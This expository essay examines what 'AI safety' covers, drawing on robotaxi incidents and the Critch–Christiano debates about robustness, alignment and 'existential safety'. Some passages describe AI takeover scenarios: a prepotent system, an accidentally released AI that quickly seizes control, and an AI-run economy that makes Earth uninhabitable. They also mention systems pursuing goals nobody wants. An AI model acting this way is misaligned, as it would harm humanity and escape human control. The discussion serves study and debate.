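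In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission regulate robotaxis. Local officials have no such power, which annoyed one state senator Baron interviewed for *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious crashes. Outside government, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compares the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. When IIHS published a study of Waymo's cars in July 2026, the Governors Highway Safety Association responded the same day with a statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026).

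None of these six bodies has "AI" in its name, though four have "safety". It was therefore roughly true that the AI safety community left car crashes to others, although "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the community's best-known paper, counted the verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system as related work. But this division of labour doesn't settle what "AI safety" means, just as a broken leg is still a medical problem even though heart surgeons don't treat it.

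### A car that meets rain

Critch's main example of a technical problem in car safety was a car that learns to drive in dry conditions and then has to drive in rain. This is distribution shift, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a robot that learns to clean offices and is then used in a factory.

An example with invented numbers shows why the change is dangerous. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) and has learned to start braking 30 metres before a stopped truck. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *μ* measures how well the tyres grip the road. If *μ* is 0.8 on a dry road, the car stops in about 26 metres, with 4 to spare. If rain halves the grip, the car needs 51 metres and hits the truck at about 13 metres per second. The software braked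 at the same distance as on every successful trip, and more tests on dry roads, however many, would not have exposed the fault.

Critch described two ways a better car could cope. It could notice that the conditions were unlike its training and pull over in time, which requires recognising that something is unfamiliar without having seen examples of it. Or it could learn to drive in the rain as it went along, which requires experimenting without crashing, a problem Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration.

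Something close to Critch's example happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. An empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's report on the recall, the software might allow a car "to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*).

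The cars had evidently detected something, because they slowed down, but they didn't respond correctly. Waymo's first remedy did more to keep the cars away from floods than to teach them how to handle one. On the day of the accident it tightened its weather restrictions and changed the maps its cars used, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), while a full software fix took longer. It isn't clear whether Waymo's training had left out flooded roads, so this may not have been distribution shift in the strict sense. But it was the kind of failure that research on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under changed conditions, is supposed to prevent.

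### The incentive argument

Critch thought society needed robustness, but when he asked himself whether research on it was especially useful for reducing existential risk, he answered, "No. Frankly, not at all." He reasoned that companies had to solve the problem before they could sell their products. Since he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would ignore it, he thought one more idea from a researcher worried about extinction would add little.

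He put numbers on this view a few months later. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields of research out of 10 for how much new contributions would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a person worried about such a catastrophe could learn from the field, and how neglected it was. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the ten were:

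| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a system works inside) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

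Critch gave two reasons for the 1 in the first row. He argued that progress on robustness would mostly help companies use more AI sooner, and that researchers in the area seldom thought hard about society, which left them "collectively blind" to the consequences of what they were helping to build. Commercial incentives support the first reason, because a company waiting for its product to become reliable enough to sell can sell it sooner if outside researchers help.

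Critch gave fairness a 6, although an unfair loan decision harms far fewer people than extinction would, so he wasn't arguing that small harms don't count. He valued research on fairness because it showed that companies could meet a public demand about how their AI behaved, which made it easier to hold them to later demands. He gave only a 1 to preference learning, which many researchers pursued because they feared an AI catastrophe.

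### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, questioned the reasoning in a comment under Critch's post. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. On that assumption, better research changes when the system is released but not how reliable it is at release. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. He gave the example of a company that releases a system once the sum of its reliability and speed passes a threshold.

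Suppose a system starts with 60 points for reliability and 50 for speed, and both rise by 5 points a month. Extra research raises its starting reliability by 10 points.

| Rule for release | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 80 | Month 4, reliability 80, speed 70 | Month 2, reliability 80, speed 60 |
| Reliability plus speed must reach 150 | Month 4, reliability 80, speed 70 | Month 3, reliability 85, speed 65 |

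The system is slower under both rules. Under the first, it comes out two months early and is no more reliable, while under the second it comes out one month early and is more reliable. If reliable AI is good for the world, the research has then done some good that doesn't show under the first rule.

Critch confirmed that Christiano had understood him, and held to his position. He thought reliability mattered so much in decisions to release real technology that it was "roughly-correct to treat it as the only factor". He thought slower progress on robustness would delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would improve the technology's quality or safety at release. He still recommended robustness to people worried about extinction for what they could learn from it, and did not want researchers to avoid it.

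Neither of them offered data on how companies decide when to release a product, so the exchange did not settle the matter. The dispute was about where an extra researcher does the most good, and its outcome could not change what "AI safety" means. Critch treated these as separate questions. In the same post where he gave robustness a 1, he wrote that AI safety "includes safety for self-driving cars as well as for superintelligences".

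Defining the field by what companies neglect raises another difficulty. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post, begins its list of important but disputed statements with "AI safety will not be solved on its own". If the term covered only problems that companies would leave unsolved, that statement would be true by definition, and nobody could sensibly dispute it. A problem would also leave the field whenever a company took an interest in it, and return if the company lost interest.

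### Uber and Tesla

On 18 March 2018, two years before Critch used Uber as an example in his interview, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is one of the cases in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper by Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute. Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described and looked for real events that fitted them.

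Uber's software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. A human operator was in the car to handle such failures but had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but seldom did. The NTSB named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

Raji and Dobbe found a similar pattern in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, couldn't tell the white side of a truck from the sky, so it neither braked nor warned the driver. The driver could have overridden it but did nothing. The NTSB named "overreliance on automation" among the key causes. It also found that monitoring how drivers used the steering wheel, as Tesla did, was not a good way to check whether they were paying attention.

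These cases weaken the incentive argument but don't refute it. Uber had a strong incentive to develop software that recognised pedestrians, and it was testing its cars on public roads to do so. But it neglected the supervision meant to protect people during the tests. A company's interest in a good finished product doesn't guarantee that it will take care while developing one. Critch was talking mainly about finished products, so he could accept all this and still expect the software to become robust.

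Raji and Dobbe argued that AI safety research looked too much at the designer's control over a system and too little at the people around it. They also used cases from outside driving. Their example of side effects was a lawsuit against Netflix over the release of viewers' records for its recommendation contest. They illustrated the difficulty of oversight with a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred it from patients' records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journals instead. After regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but there were too few cases to change Watson's recommendations. The program closed before any physician used the tool with real patients.

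Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever blame such failures on a technical malfunction. The handful of cases they had picked to fit the categories can't support so broad a claim. The Waymo flood recall, for example, concerned a software defect in driverless cars. Dobbe (2025) returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to an international report on AI safety. Raji and Dobbe took for granted that a fatal car crash belonged in a paper about AI safety.

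### Waymo's record

Waymo is a better test of the incentive argument because it has a finished product and a lot of data. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company calculated that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

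An outside study supports this. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. This restriction matters because companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reports from several companies would have reached the police. Of that 22%, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven roughly 50 million miles, or about 1.3 crashes per million miles.

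The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, the one company that volunteered its mileage. The figures therefore cover one leading company and do not show whether its competitors responded equally well to the same incentives.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. In May 2026 it stopped its freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and began restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, as Kelety (2026)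 reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that its cars had not hurt anyone or hit anything, but it suspended freeway rides in other states as well. Both sides can be right, because a car that enters a construction zone is a hazard to the workers there even if it doesn't hit them.

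Critch predicted that companies wouldn't neglect robustness, and Waymo hasn't, though he didn't predict that they would succeed at the first attempt. Waymo had judged its cars ready to go back on the freeway before a public regulator decided that they weren't. Commercial incentives look strong here partly because a state agency can revoke Waymo's permission to operate. This fits Critch's account, since he expected the public to become "real angry" with companies over the kinds of safety that were obviously their job.

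The freeway ban is also relevant to Critch's dispute with Christiano. The DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is the kind of fixed standard Critch assumed, and better research would help Waymo meet it sooner. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. If regulators and passengers come to expect more as the technology improves, research on reliability will make the cars on the road safer, even under Critch's rule.

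### Whether the solutions carry over

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that some solutions to present-day safety problems would generalise to existential ones. He therefore didn't fully accept the remaining defence of the remark, which is that lessons from cars won't help with much more capable AI.

In his post on research areas, he gave an example of how robustness might apply to a whole society. In the example, people carry out an operation a million times, such as handing a task to an AI system, and a single failure could be disastrous. If each operation is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are safe is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For that chance to reach 55%, *p* must be about 99.99994%. If *p* is 99.999%, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

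Critch then asked how anyone could know that an operation that had been safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times as the setting kept changing. He called this a special case of robustness to distribution shift. A self-driving car faces the same kind of problem in the rain, though with far less at stake.

Christiano responded to this passage. Testers can check a system's behaviour only before its release, and robustness research aims to ensure that good behaviour lasts afterwards. According to Christiano, many people believed that much of the expected harm from AI would come from behaviour that testers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training. If those people are right, robustness is near the centre of the problem of preventing catastrophe. Critch thought other dangers were larger, especially those that arise when many AI systems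 and institutions interact.

Two researchers who both feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about how much robustness research could do to prevent one. Methods tuned to road markings and braking distances probably won't help, but a general method for recognising unfamiliar conditions might. Anyone who dismissed car safety because its methods wouldn't transfer was taking a side in an unresolved technical question.

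### A safety engineer's objection

Some safety engineers also distinguished "AI safety" from their own field. In November 2018, Schaefer (2018), a research engineer at MIT, started a short discussion titled *AI and safety* on a mailing list for system safety specialists by recommending the website of Victoria Krakovna, a researcher "involved in AI safety". Ladkin (2018), a safety engineer in Bielefeld, Germany, replied that the term "may or may not have anything to do with safety as we conceive it".

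Ladkin quoted a description that divided AI safety into short-, mid- and long-term work. The short-term part covered problems such as corrupted training data, biased models and models that nobody could interpret. The mid-term part included preventing side effects and "safely generalizing out of domain", and the long-term part dealt with superintelligence. Ladkin complained that nothing in the description connected these features to injury or damage, although safety usually meant avoiding them. He suspected that the description was really about reliability, which he and his colleagues had been pointing out for three decades was being confused with safety.

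Reliability means doing the same job correctly time after time. A factory press can close on schedule every time and still be unsafe because it closes on a worker's hand, while a car that often fails to start is safe in a garage. Reliability and safety are harder to separate in robotaxis, because a car that stops whenever its software can't handle a situation may block an ambulance.

Ladkin had a point about the description, which listed properties of software without saying how they could hurt anyone. A model that nobody can interpret injures no one until somebody uses it. But he went too far if he meant that these properties have no connection to harm. "Safely generalizing out of domain" is what the self-driving car in the rain has to do, and when it fails, people get hurt.

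Morgan (2018), another member of the list, thought Ladkin was focusing on details and missing the larger problem. Morgan argued that engineers knew so little about how AI went wrong that they would struggle even to classify its failures, and that they first had to gain experience of them. In a message that Morgan quoted, Ladkin answered with the method of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Engineers should look at where in a system they want to put a neural network and work out whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce the risk or take the network out.

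Ladkin thought a network that had stopped learning might qualify under that test, but one that kept learning in use would not. He pointed out that airworthiness rules require proof of very low risk, about one in a billion for some control systems, and that nobody could provide it for such networks.

Morgan replied that the method depends on engineers being able to identify how a system might fail. AI is useful because it finds solutions people don't think of, and for the same reason it may fail in ways they never suspect. Morgan wanted a database of cases in which AI had behaved unexpectedly, whether or not anyone had been in danger. Schaefer's first message had linked to a similar list, of learning systems that made undesirable choices when given a specification. So Morgan, a safety engineer, had a practical use for the kind of AI safety research that Ladkin doubted was about safety.

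Others were already trying to combine the two traditions. The call for papers for SafeAI, a workshop on "Artificial Intelligence Safety" held in Honolulu in January 2019, described safety as "a design principle" and asked researchers to bring technological and ethical perspectives together in "the engineering problem". Submissions had closed five days before Ladkin sent his message.

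## The 2020 proposal to separate existential safety from safety

In June 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave the narrow sense of "AI safety" its own name, "existential safety", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They reviewed 29 research areas that might help prevent human extinction. They kept "AI safety" as the broad term, writing that it should cover any safety issue that arises from using AI, "whether the application or its impact is small or large in scope".

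Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They reviewed five earlier agendas, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and one that Krueger had helped to write, and found that none discussed it directly. On the web page for their report, Critch wrote that he hoped people in AI safety and AI ethics would come to accept existential safety as a "less-ambiguously-defined area" of interest.

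Critch explained the proposal in his September interview with the Future of Life Institute and again in his November post on research areas. His definitions of both "existential safety" and "safety" changed between the two.

### Acute risks

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that safety "usually means minimizing acute risks". He used "acute risk" to mean the risk of a harmful event at a definite place and time, such as a car crash. He thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had captured this idea very well.

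Critch called extinction acute only "on a geological time scale" and said that many ways of destroying the Earth "don't happen like a car accident". Someone who compared the Earth a century before extinction with the Earth a century after would see an abrupt change, he said, but the people living through it might see a process that took years.

They might not have a single culprit either. Critch's example was a patient who sees a neurologist during the COVID-19 pandemic and gets a big bill because nobody asked the insurer to authorise the visit. The patient, the doctor and the administrator could each have caught the mistake, but none of them wanted it to happen and no one in particular was at fault. Critch said that this sort of bureaucratic failure "is what is going to kill humanity".

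People often treat preventing such failures as a matter of ethics, which Critch described as principles for getting many agents "to work together and not mess things up for each other". He concluded that existential safety resembles safety, because there is a definite catastrophe to avoid, and also ethics, because many parties with different aims may cause that catastrophe together.

### Two definitions of existential safety

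In ARCHES and in the interview, existential safety meant only preventing human extinction. Critch and Krueger left out Bostrom's futures in which humanity survives but never flourishes, partly to avoid arguing about what counts as flourishing, and partly because few readers would expect the word "existential" to cover them. They also left out the possibility that humanity might let itself die out while still able to prevent it, so their subject was, strictly, "involuntary human extinction".

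By November, Critch was defining AI existential safety more broadly, as keeping AI from exposing humanity to risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". He thought this definition was fairly consistent with Bostrom's use of "existential risk", and that it would last because it made clear how the term related to existence.

The wider definition brings back disputes over which outcomes are as bad as extinction, which Critch had wanted to avoid. Suppose two researchers are trying to prevent a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and only one of them thinks it would be as bad as extinction. Under the September definition, neither works on existential safety, and both work on what Critch called "societal scale" risk. Under the November definition, the one who thinks it would be as bad would say they both work on existential safety, and the other would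 say neither does.

Critch seems to have accepted this problem to stay consistent with established usage. Paul Christiano wrote in a comment that, without a definition, he would take the phrase to mean reducing the existential risk posed by AI. Critch replied that this was what he intended. He added that if he could have rewritten Bostrom's terminology, "existential risk" would mean a risk to humanity's existence, and "existential-level risk" would mean anything of the same moral significance. But Bostrom's usage was already on Wikipedia, and Critch thought it might be too late to change it.

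The post also defined the neighbouring terms:

| Term | Meaning in Critch's post |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Getting AI systems to avoid risks |
| AI existential safety | Avoiding risks from AI at least as grave as human extinction |
| AI ethics | Principles that AI developers and systems should follow |
| AI governance | Identifying norms for AI developers and systems, and enforcing them |
| AI alignment | Getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants |

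The definition of safety no longer includes the word "acute", which affects how safety relates to existential safety. If safety covers only acute risks, it excludes a slow extinction, and the two fields merely overlap. If safety covers all risks, existential safety is a special case of it, as Critch wrote in November.

### Why the terms should not be synonyms

Critch complained that people on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites for discussing AI risk, used "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. He understood why people might want to unite under the phrase "AI safety", since almost everyone can support it. But he thought nobody should insist that it always meant existential safety.

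He predicted that the narrow usage would not last as AI safety research became more popular. He also thought existential safety deserved attention without confusion from discussions of self-driving cars. And he wanted to keep the broad sense because safety in general was a principle around which people could "form alliances and share ideas".

The argument about attention gives people worried about extinction a reason to keep calling their work "AI safety", since they may lose some of the expected rise in interest if they give up the name. Critch would probably have answered that they could keep using it, so long as they didn't claim it exclusively.

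Some of the people the proposal was meant for welcomed it. Christiano "strongly" agreed that separate terms were useful, though he found "AI existential safety forum" a bit of a mouthful. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post written the month after the interview, urged everyone working on existential risk from AI to adopt more precise terms, starting with "AI existential safety".

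### How present-day systems bear on existential safety

Critch and Krueger did not want the two fields to ignore each other. They made three claims about the AI systems of 2020:

- **The systems posed no existential risk.** They were too limited in what they could do and in how people used them.
- **Their safety problems might still matter for existential safety.** A way to stop self-driving cars from hurting people might also work for much more powerful systems. A method that worked only for the cars could be dangerous later, by giving people a false sense of security.
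- **So might problems that people don't usually call safety problems.** An unfair or unaccountable algorithm may not injure anyone. But if such systems came to have a global impact, governing them badly could endanger the public, just as governing human institutions badly can.

The first claim was only about the technology of the time. Critch and Krueger thought it plausible that later AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the century.

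In the interview, Critch illustrated the second claim with a car, saying that existential safety "is humanity doesn't crash". An engineer can describe a car at any moment by a list of numbers, such as its position, speed and engine temperature. Some combinations of these numbers are safe, meaning that the car is on the road and isn't overheating, and the engineer's task is to keep the car within them for the whole journey. For humanity, the list would include the oxygen in the air, the temperature and the supply of food and water, and the safe combinations would be those in which people can live.

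Critch and Krueger argued that *S* is small, in what they called the "Human Fragility Argument". Machines can already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people cannot survive without them. Most ways of transforming the Earth would therefore kill people without harming the machines doing the transforming.

The analogy has limits. An engineer knows roughly where the road ends and can crash many test cars, but nobody can run such tests on humanity. A car also has only one driver, and Critch thought it was mathematically harder to keep a decentralised system of many agents within limits than a single system.

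Critch and Krueger called an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even if everyone alive agreed to try. Critch contrasted this with a robot salesman that covers every roof with cheap solar panels. The robot might transform world politics, but people could stop it by not answering the door.

A prepotent system doesn't have to be an AGI, just as a virus doesn't have to be intelligent to kill a person if it copies itself faster than the immune system can respond. "AGI safety", the name Muehlhauser had disliked least, would therefore have been too narrow for Critch and Krueger's subject.

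### A million operations

Preventing extinction also requires a different standard of success from preventing car crashes. Critch gives the example of an operation that happens a million times, such as one AI system upgrading another. For a 55% chance that none of these operations leads to disaster, each would have to be about 99.99994% safe, which allows about one failure in 1.7 million tries.

To raise the chance of survival from 55% to 99%, each operation could fail only about once in 100 million tries. Critch called a million operations a modest number, given the size of the world's population. But the calculation is too strict if failures tend to happen together, for instance because every copy of a system has the same flaw.

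Compare the imaginary taxi fleet with one injury crash every five million miles, in a city that accepts one every two million. If the average ride is five miles long, each ride is 99.9999% safe:

| Safety of each operation | Expected failures in a million | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.9999% (the taxis) | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99994% (Critch's figure) | 0.6 | 55% |
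| 99.999999% | 0.01 | 99% |

The city cares about the middle column, the expected number of crashes. It expects one in a million rides and would have accepted two or three. For extinction, only the last column matters, because it gives the chance of at least one crash. If a single crash would end humanity, the taxis' excellent record would mean a 63% chance of extinction over a million rides.

Critch applied the same reasoning to harms that build up, such as pollution or resource depletion. To keep the total below 100 units of "societal destruction", a million operations must average less than 0.0001 units each. (Critch wrote 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.) An accident rate would not measure this kind of harm, because every operation can go as planned and still add to the total.

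### Why "alignment" is no substitute

Many researchers who feared an AI catastrophe called their work "alignment", but Critch thought this was also a poor name for existential safety. He traced the idea of alignment in AI to a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter that, as far as he knew, had nothing to do with extinction. Companies have good commercial reasons to make AI do what customers want, and Critch counted the Netflix challenge as an alignment problem.

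His main objection was that systems can each serve their owners faithfully and still do terrible harm together. He compared this to air pollution. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute, but each person gains by driving to work, and most of the damage falls on other people.

Suppose a thousand people each own an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants. Each system can take a shortcut that earns its owner $10 but causes $20 of damage, spread evenly over all thousand people. The owner's share of that damage is 2 cents, so the shortcut is worth $9.98 to the owner, whatever the others do. If all the systems take it, every owner gains $10 and loses $20, and so ends up $10 worse off even though each system is perfectly aligned with its owner.

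ARCHES described how a process like this might end in extinction. People set up companies that AI runs without human staff, first in industries such as finance and manufacturing, and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need. People then have nothing to offer them in trade, and so no way to influence them. Meanwhile, the companies' waste or use of resources makes the Earth uninhabitable. No single team builds this economy, so nobody is responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger thought researchers should prepare for this scenario, though they did not predict it would happen.

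They argued that most technical research on catastrophic risk had been about one person or institution giving instructions to one AI system, an arrangement they called "single/single delegation". They expected any success there to lead quickly to a world of many owners and many systems, because a system's creators would want to sell copies, competitors would imitate it, and outsiders would demand a share of control.

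Critch's post gave further objections to using "alignment" and "existential safety" as synonyms. He argued that doing so would offend people who cared about either subject, since each group would think its own was the obvious one to discuss, and that each subject deserved a name that did not "secretly" mean the other. More controversially, he argued that progress on alignment would speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time to negotiate treaties about it. He therefore thought alignment research, as researchers then framed it, was valuable for existential safety mainly because of what people could learn from it.

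Critch himself had not kept the two words entirely separate. ARCHES calls a prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive it. He told the Future of Life Institute that "unsurvivable" would have been a better word, but that some readers of a draft had preferred "misaligned".

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed with Critch about the names but disagreed about the value of alignment research. He offered what he called a standard argument for it. AI systems might end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems were trying to do would make this less likely. He wasn't sure which step Critch rejected.

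He also thought that aligned systems could work through existing institutions. A company or government can use an aligned AI just as an individual can. Systems that represent individual people could deal with one another in markets and democracies. They might also help people negotiate agreements.

In the shortcut example, the thousand owners could vote to ban it, since a ban would leave each of them $10 better off. Their AI systems could explain this to them and help draft the law. This would work well if all the owners lived under one government. If they lived in many countries, they would need a treaty, and each country would be tempted to let the others bear the cost.

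ARCHES gives historical examples on both sides of the question of whether institutions would cope with powerful AI, but does not try to settle it. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. But competing firms' trading algorithms produced the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger argued that it was wise to work on the technical problems of many owners and many systems before society needed the answers.

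Critch replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems that served their users and also fitted into society, meaning that other people could see how the systems worked and that they were fair and beneficial. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. He thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from problems like these than from individual systems misaligned with their users.

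No society full of powerful, well-aligned AI systems existed to show whether Critch or Christiano was right. Even if Christiano was right, "alignment" and "existential safety" would still mean different things, since alignment would be a means to existential safety, as good brakes are a means to road safety. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI with society, and thought that which should come first depended on how hard each was and how much one relied on the other. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that the social problem should come first.

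### Governance demands

Critch thought that computer scientists could do most for existential safety by preparing for "governance demands", his phrase for social and political pressure on how AI affects society. The public might demand that AI be fair, or that it not lead to human extinction. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years of research away, but less easily if researchers have already published a solution. Critch argued that researchers who show in advance that a demand is feasible make it easier for governments to turn it into law.

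Two commenters used this idea to defend the research that Critch had rated low. Nisan suggested that better alignment methods would support a demand that companies not sell AI that does things "literally no one wants". Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that most demands would require a system to have a hard-to-define property, such as fairness. Engineers would need to train the system to have that property and then make sure the property held in new situations. These tasks are close to preference learning and robustness, the two areas to which Critch had given his lowest helpfulness score.

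Daniel Filan doubted that governance demands were as benign as Critch made them sound. Established companies sometimes "capture" their regulators and get rules lenient towards them and strict towards new competitors. People also regulate activities they don't understand and don't want to allow. Filan thought most people would see an example of this in either abortion law in many conservative American states or gun law in many liberal ones.

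Critch had praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for giving humanity a bargaining position against technology companies, at least in Europe. Filan objected that this confused the people of Europe with the European Union. Filan thought it mattered more whether the rules were good than how many people had a say in them.

Filan made an exception for existential safety, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company's staff about how dangerous its technology is. Filan thought letting more people make demands of AI companies was likely to help with existential safety, even if it led to bad rules elsewhere.

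Critch replied that he valued the GDPR because it had started a process of governments telling companies what their systems could and couldn't do with information about people. He disagreed with Filan's analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Researchers then have to decide which demands are legitimate, which is hard, although "don't cause human extinction" is an easier case than most.

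### Sudden takeovers and slow harms

Critch's idea that safety deals with acute risks does not cleanly separate safety from existential safety, because extinction could be sudden. One of the dangers in ARCHES is that a team builds an AI it knows is dangerous and then accidentally releases it, which Critch and Krueger compared to a nuclear meltdown. If such a system quickly took over, the disaster would happen at a specific place and time, like a crash.

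Other writers on AI risk have also described extinction in the language of accidents. *Proposal*, a forum post, recommends calling it a type of accident "from operating heavy machinery", so that listeners don't mistake it for deliberate misuse. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* calls the danger from AGI itself "acute" and expresses hope for an AGI that can "safely end the acute risk period".

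Harm can also be slow without threatening humanity's survival. Critch and Krueger thought that many people would find the future bleak if machines gradually replaced human workers, but that this alone would not endanger humanity's existence. Engineers count slow harms as safety problems too. ISO/IEC's definition of harm includes damage to people's health and sets no time limit, so it covers dust that ruins workers' lungs over twenty years.

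How fast a harm happens and how large it is are therefore separate questions:

| | Short of extinction | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | An AI escapes and quickly makes the Earth uninhabitable |
| Gradual | Machines replace most human workers | An economy of machines slowly uses up what people need to live |

Some catastrophes would be both sudden and gradual. Critch and Krueger distinguished extinction itself from the moment after which people can no longer prevent it. In the interview, Critch gave the example of a technology that becomes unsurvivable in 2085. People would be doomed from then on, even if they noticed nothing unusual at the time and lived long afterwards. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites a later paper by Kasirzadeh that calls the sudden and gradual routes "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risk from AI.

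The case for a separate name doesn't depend on the word "acute", since neither of Critch's definitions of existential safety mentions speed, and his November definition of safety dropped the idea. His point about ethics still matters for research, because someone who looks only for accidents could miss a catastrophe that builds up from millions of operations that all went as planned. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later argued against drawing a sharp boundary between existential and lesser harms within AI safety. The November version doesn't require one, because it makes existential safety part of AI safety, which also covers car crashes.

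## Competing names after 2020

Some writers took up "existential safety" as Critch had hoped. Burden and colleagues put it in the title of their 2023 history and used his wider definition from November 2020. They needed one name for a subject that had gone by several, and applied the term even to Yudkowsky's early work, which predates it by years.

In 2022 the AI researcher Sam Bowman wrote a guide for newcomers with an entry headed "AI Safety/AI Alignment/AGI Safety/AI Existential Safety/AI X-Risk", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. He used all five names to mean ensuring that future progress in AI doesn't end in catastrophe for civilisation. Critch had complained about this habit of treating such names as synonyms. Bowman himself called "AI safety" the most common of the five but "extremely vague", and warned that many projects and funders using the phrase had little to do with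 that kind of catastrophe.

The website AISafety.info, whose team of specialists and volunteers writes introductions to the subject, defines "AI safety" broadly but says it uses the phrase more narrowly. *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* defines AI safety as preventing harm from AI, then explains that the phrase often refers to existential risks, "which is how we use it", and that it can also include accidents caused by self-driving cars. The team uses the newer name too. In a note above another article, it describes its output as "AI safety intro content" and, two sentences later, as articles on "AI existential safety".

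*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* similarly uses "AI safety" to mean alignment. It notes that other communities use the term for self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft, and acknowledges that clearer distinctions might be better. This position is close to the remark Critch reported hearing, but milder, because the guide puts cars outside alignment while accepting that other people call work on them AI safety.

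### One domain in six

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letter, makes the clearest use of "existential safety" as Critch intended it. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts, including Krueger, graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | One of the indicators | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
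| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Protecting users' privacy | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Setting measurable limits on risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Having a credible strategy against catastrophe | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protecting whistleblowers | B |
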